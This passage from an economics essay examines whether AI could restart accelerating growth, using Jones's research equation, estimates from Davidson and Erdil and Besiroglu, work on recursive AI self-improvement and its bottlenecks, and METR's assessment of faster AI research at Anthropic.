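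Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to size (an exponent of 1), when any exponent above zero leads to a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that the more important question was whether the exponent was above zero. Roodman said he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and that those episodes may all be in the past.

Giving up the single curve would not make another acceleration unlikely. Hanson extrapolated from the growth phases he had identified and projected a new one within about a century, in which output would double every couple of weeks. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* uses this to argue that a history of distinct phases leaves a growth explosion this century plausible, though the case for one is somewhat weaker. Even Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should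 put the odds of at least one more jump above 50%, depending on their starting assumptions. But two jumps are a very small sample, and he considers an explosion less likely than believers in the hyperbola do. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record, and bases the rest of his judgment on what is happening in technology.

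## Why the acceleration stopped and whether AI could restart it

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy finds that income per head in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with some sign of a recent slowdown. Kremer's simple equation, in which technology advances in proportion to the number of people, wrongly predicts that technology would now be advancing nearly three times as fast as in 1960. To test the essay's claims about causes, we need an equation that allows for diminishing returns to research.

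### One equation, three cases

The economist Charles Jones introduced such an equation in 1995, and most recent models of AI-driven growth build on it:

yearly increase in A = δ·A^φ·R^λ

A is the level of technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. λ is 1 if twice the researchers make twice the progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work. φ measures how past discoveries affect the next one. If φ is 1, a fixed number of researchers improves technology by the same percentage every year, which is what Kremer assumed. If φ is below 1, each further 1% improvement takes more effort than the last.

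Suppose first that the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n and φ is below 1. Dividing the equation by A gives technology's growth rate, δ·A^(φ−1)·R^λ. This rate holds steady when the growth in R^λ exactly offsets the fall in A^(φ−1), so

growth rate of A = λn / (1 − φ)

With λ at 1 and φ at −2, increasing the number of researchers by 3% a year produces 1% annual growth. If the number of researchers then stops rising, growth falls to 0.5% after 33 years and 0.25% after a century.

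This complicates the claim in *1960* that growth should stay constant if population stays the same. Alexander uses "the same" to mean only "not growing hyperbolically", which covers both a level population and an exponentially growing one. A level population gives constant growth only if φ is exactly 1, while an exponentially growing one does so only if φ is below 1. Recent history looks like the second case, since Davidson reports that the number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years while income per head has grown at a constant rate. Steady growth therefore depends on a research workforce that keeps expanding.

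In the second case, output pays for research but nothing else grows. Output is then proportional to A, and so is research effort if it gets a fixed share of output. The yearly increase in A is therefore proportional to A^(φ+λ), so growth is hyperbolic only if φ + λ is greater than 1. In the example the sum is −1, so growth slows.

The third case adds AI that people can build from output and that does both research and production. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, write output as A·K^β, where K covers machines and AI workers, and 1% more K gives β% more output. In the notation used here, growth is hyperbolic if

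λ/(1 − φ) + β > 1

The first term is the long-run return to research, the percentage by which technology eventually rises if research effort rises by 1% and stays there. Growth speeds up if reinvesting 1% more output raises output by more than 1%. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, β is 1, and any positive return to research is enough to speed up growth. If β is 0, the condition is the same as in the second case.

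Erdil and Besiroglu take a return of 0.32 for the US economy from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The table applies that figure to four situations.

| What grows along with output | β | β + 0.32 | Growth if nothing else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 0 | 0.32 | Fades |
| Research and machines | 0.3 | 0.62 | Fades |
| Research and people, on fixed land | 0.67 | 0.99 | Almost exponential |
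| Research, machines and AI workers | 1 | 1.32 | Hyperbolic |

The 0.3 is a conventional weight for capital. The third row describes the Malthusian regime, using the two-thirds weight for labour from the earlier example of Kremer's model, and it fits poorly with the essay's account. With diminishing returns as steep as today's and that much weight on land, even the old feedback between population and ideas would barely have kept growth steady. If growth did accelerate for thousands of years, either ideas were easier to find or land mattered less than the row assumes.

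### What ended the acceleration

Davidson supports Alexander's demographic explanation. Labour, capital and technology all used to grow with output, and together they gave increasing returns. The demographic transition then broke the link between output and labour, and capital and technology alone weren't enough to keep growth accelerating. But Davidson dates the transition to about 1880, shortly before growth in the richest economies stopped accelerating. Alexander's mechanism may therefore be right, even though the 1960 date is probably due in good part to catch-up growth.

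Diminishing returns explain something the previous explanation doesn't, which is why acceleration didn't resume as the number of researchers went on rising. Progress in computer chips, for example, took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But diminishing returns that were there all along can't explain why acceleration stopped when it did, so the previous explanation is still needed.

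Researchers multiplied faster than people because a rising share of people went into research, so there was no shortage of researchers in 1960. But the share can't rise forever. If population grows by 1% a year and the number of researchers by 3%, it doubles about every 35 years. Once the share levels off, technology in the example above slows from 1% growth to a third of 1%. The rising share has so far hidden much of the effect of slower population growth, which is why Davidson considers stagnation this century highly plausible.

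Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that this kind of model explains recent growth. In a competing model by the economist Pietro Peretto, new firms spread research spending more thinly over time, at exactly the rate that keeps growth constant. This implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, which Davidson finds hard to reconcile with the fact that a few firms dominate many markets.

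Jones took the population argument further in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), in which technology approaches a ceiling if population shrinks. For example, if technology initially grows at 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, technology never gets more than 59% above its starting level.

The evidence on birth rates seems to point the other way. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) summarises a study by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott, who compared countries between 1950 and 2020, along with 722 local labour markets in the United States. A birth rate one percentage point lower in 1950 was associated with about 26% more output per working-age adult in 2020, but had no statistically significant relationship with total output. Places with fewer births also had faster productivity growth and more patents for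 labour-saving technology.

The researchers used deaths in the Second World War to separate the effect of having fewer young workers from the effect of having a smaller population. According to MIT's summary, military deaths, mostly of young men, were associated with higher income per head later on, while civilian deaths were associated with lower income. The researchers conclude that firms automate when young workers are scarce.

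This weakens the idea that machines merely replaced missing workers, because the shortage of workers seems to have encouraged invention too. But comparing countries can't show whether a smaller world population produces fewer ideas, because a country with few births can still use inventions from everywhere else. The declines ahead are also much larger. China's working-age population may fall from a peak of 1 billion to about 300 million by 2100.

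Alexander's point about tractors holds in a weaker form. Machines do help people invent, but in the table's second row the combined value for research and machines is well below 1. The economy lacked something people could build from output that could replace them in both jobs.

### Turning money into research

Alexander doubted that AI assistants would be enough because, as he wrote in the comments on *1960*, hyperbolic growth requires being able to speed up research "arbitrarily by throwing money at it". The equation supports this. If AI doubles every researcher's output once, technology's growth rate in the example jumps from 1% to 2%, then drifts back to 1%. Technology ends up permanently 26% above its old path.

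His condition is a little too strict if it means that doubling the money must double the progress, since the third case tolerates steep diminishing returns, but not a hard ceiling. One reader argued that it makes no difference whether AI assists researchers or replaces them, comparing research to farming, which still needs people even though food production no longer depends much on how many. This argument holds as long as further spending keeps reducing the human labour needed for each discovery.

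Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100, with gross world product growing more than 30% a year, is "plausible but far from certain". The economists in the most recent survey he could find expected income per head to grow by about 2.1% a year to 2100, and all of them were 90% confident that it would average less than 5%. Nobody had asked them about advanced AI, and they didn't specialize in forecasts this long, so I put limited weight on their confidence.

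Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They also show that explosive growth doesn't require hyperbolic growth, or even any technological progress. From 2023 hardware prices and the computing power of the human brain, they roughly estimate that an AI able to do an average worker's job would cost $15,000 to build. At that cost, an economy that invests 20% of its output could add AI workers and machines fast enough to grow by 30% a year. The growth rate would stay constant, so there would be no singularity, but output would double about every two and a half years.

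Newer work looks at a smaller loop, in which AI improves AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms and research effort have both been tripling each year, which puts the return to research at about 1, three times the figure for the US economy.

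The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score of AI capability. Multiplying effective computing power by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to that score. The feedback loop closes only if those 6.5 points in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, which is roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points from February 2025 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. That is 9% per point, below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high. But 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

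### What might hold it back

Some research tasks may stay human. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% takes as long as ever, research can go at most ten times as fast. In the example, a permanent tenfold increase in research effort roughly doubles technology relative to its old path, and then the old growth rate returns. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth also slows as humans become the limiting factor. Smarter AI isn't enough in that model if the number of AI researchers is fixed, which is the first case again with machines in place of people. But the human share need not stay at 10%. If it keeps shrinking, the maximum speedup keeps rising, though the last few tasks could be the hardest to automate.

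Automation could even slow discovery. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) models innovation as the combination of existing ideas. In its simulations, competition leads firms to combine ideas that are closer together. Past a certain level of automation, this outweighs the benefits of AI and knowledge grows more slowly. The result depends on the incentives in one model, and I wouldn't treat it as a forecast.

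Experiments also take time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that a process that improves in steps can reach a singularity only if the time per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. If computers design their successors, the first doubling of speed takes two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, then infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, growth settles at twelve doublings a year, which is a 4,096-fold annual increase but not a singularity. Slow experiments are therefore a much better argument against a literal singularity than against very fast growth, unless the shortest possible step takes years.

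Energy and computing power could be the fixed inputs that prevent hyperbolic growth in the third case. With a return to research of 0.32, fixed inputs would need a combined weight of at least 0.32 in production to do this. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise this objection rarely say how much growth the limits would allow. But treating the weight as constant means assuming that other inputs can always substitute for the scarce one. If AI can't run without a certain amount of electricity, extra chips add nothing once all the available electricity is in use, and β falls towards zero.

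Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, so additional AI researchers may end up waiting for the same chips. Some better algorithms also help only on larger training runs. But AI revenue pays for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. That growth also depends on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

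In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses several of these objections to dispute the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than any human. He argues that easy discoveries run out, that any one component can delay the rest, and that better hardware brings much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He also argues that evidence of strong returns at one moment doesn't show that they will last.

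I think his last argument is his best. Acceleration lasts only if the condition for it keeps holding as AI improves, and Cunningham and colleagues describe how it could hold for a while and then fail, producing a growth spurt. His point about easy discoveries is weaker against the economic version of the claim, because growth in the third case is hyperbolic even when ideas get much harder to find. An economy full of AI workers could also grow explosively even if none of them were much smarter than a person.

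### Faster research at Anthropic

There is now some direct evidence about the smaller loop. Staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), their report, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

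METR's main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

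A very good research tool could double the pace of progress once, so a single doubling doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. To show that, the faster progress would have to produce AI that speeds up research again, without extra staff or chips. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

World output is still growing by only about 3% a year. Software and algorithms are unusually easy for AI to improve because a computer can check the results quickly. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress on such narrow tasks can speed up further progress on them without a matching acceleration in the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. Firms also have to adopt the technology. In a 2026 survey they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to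 their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years.
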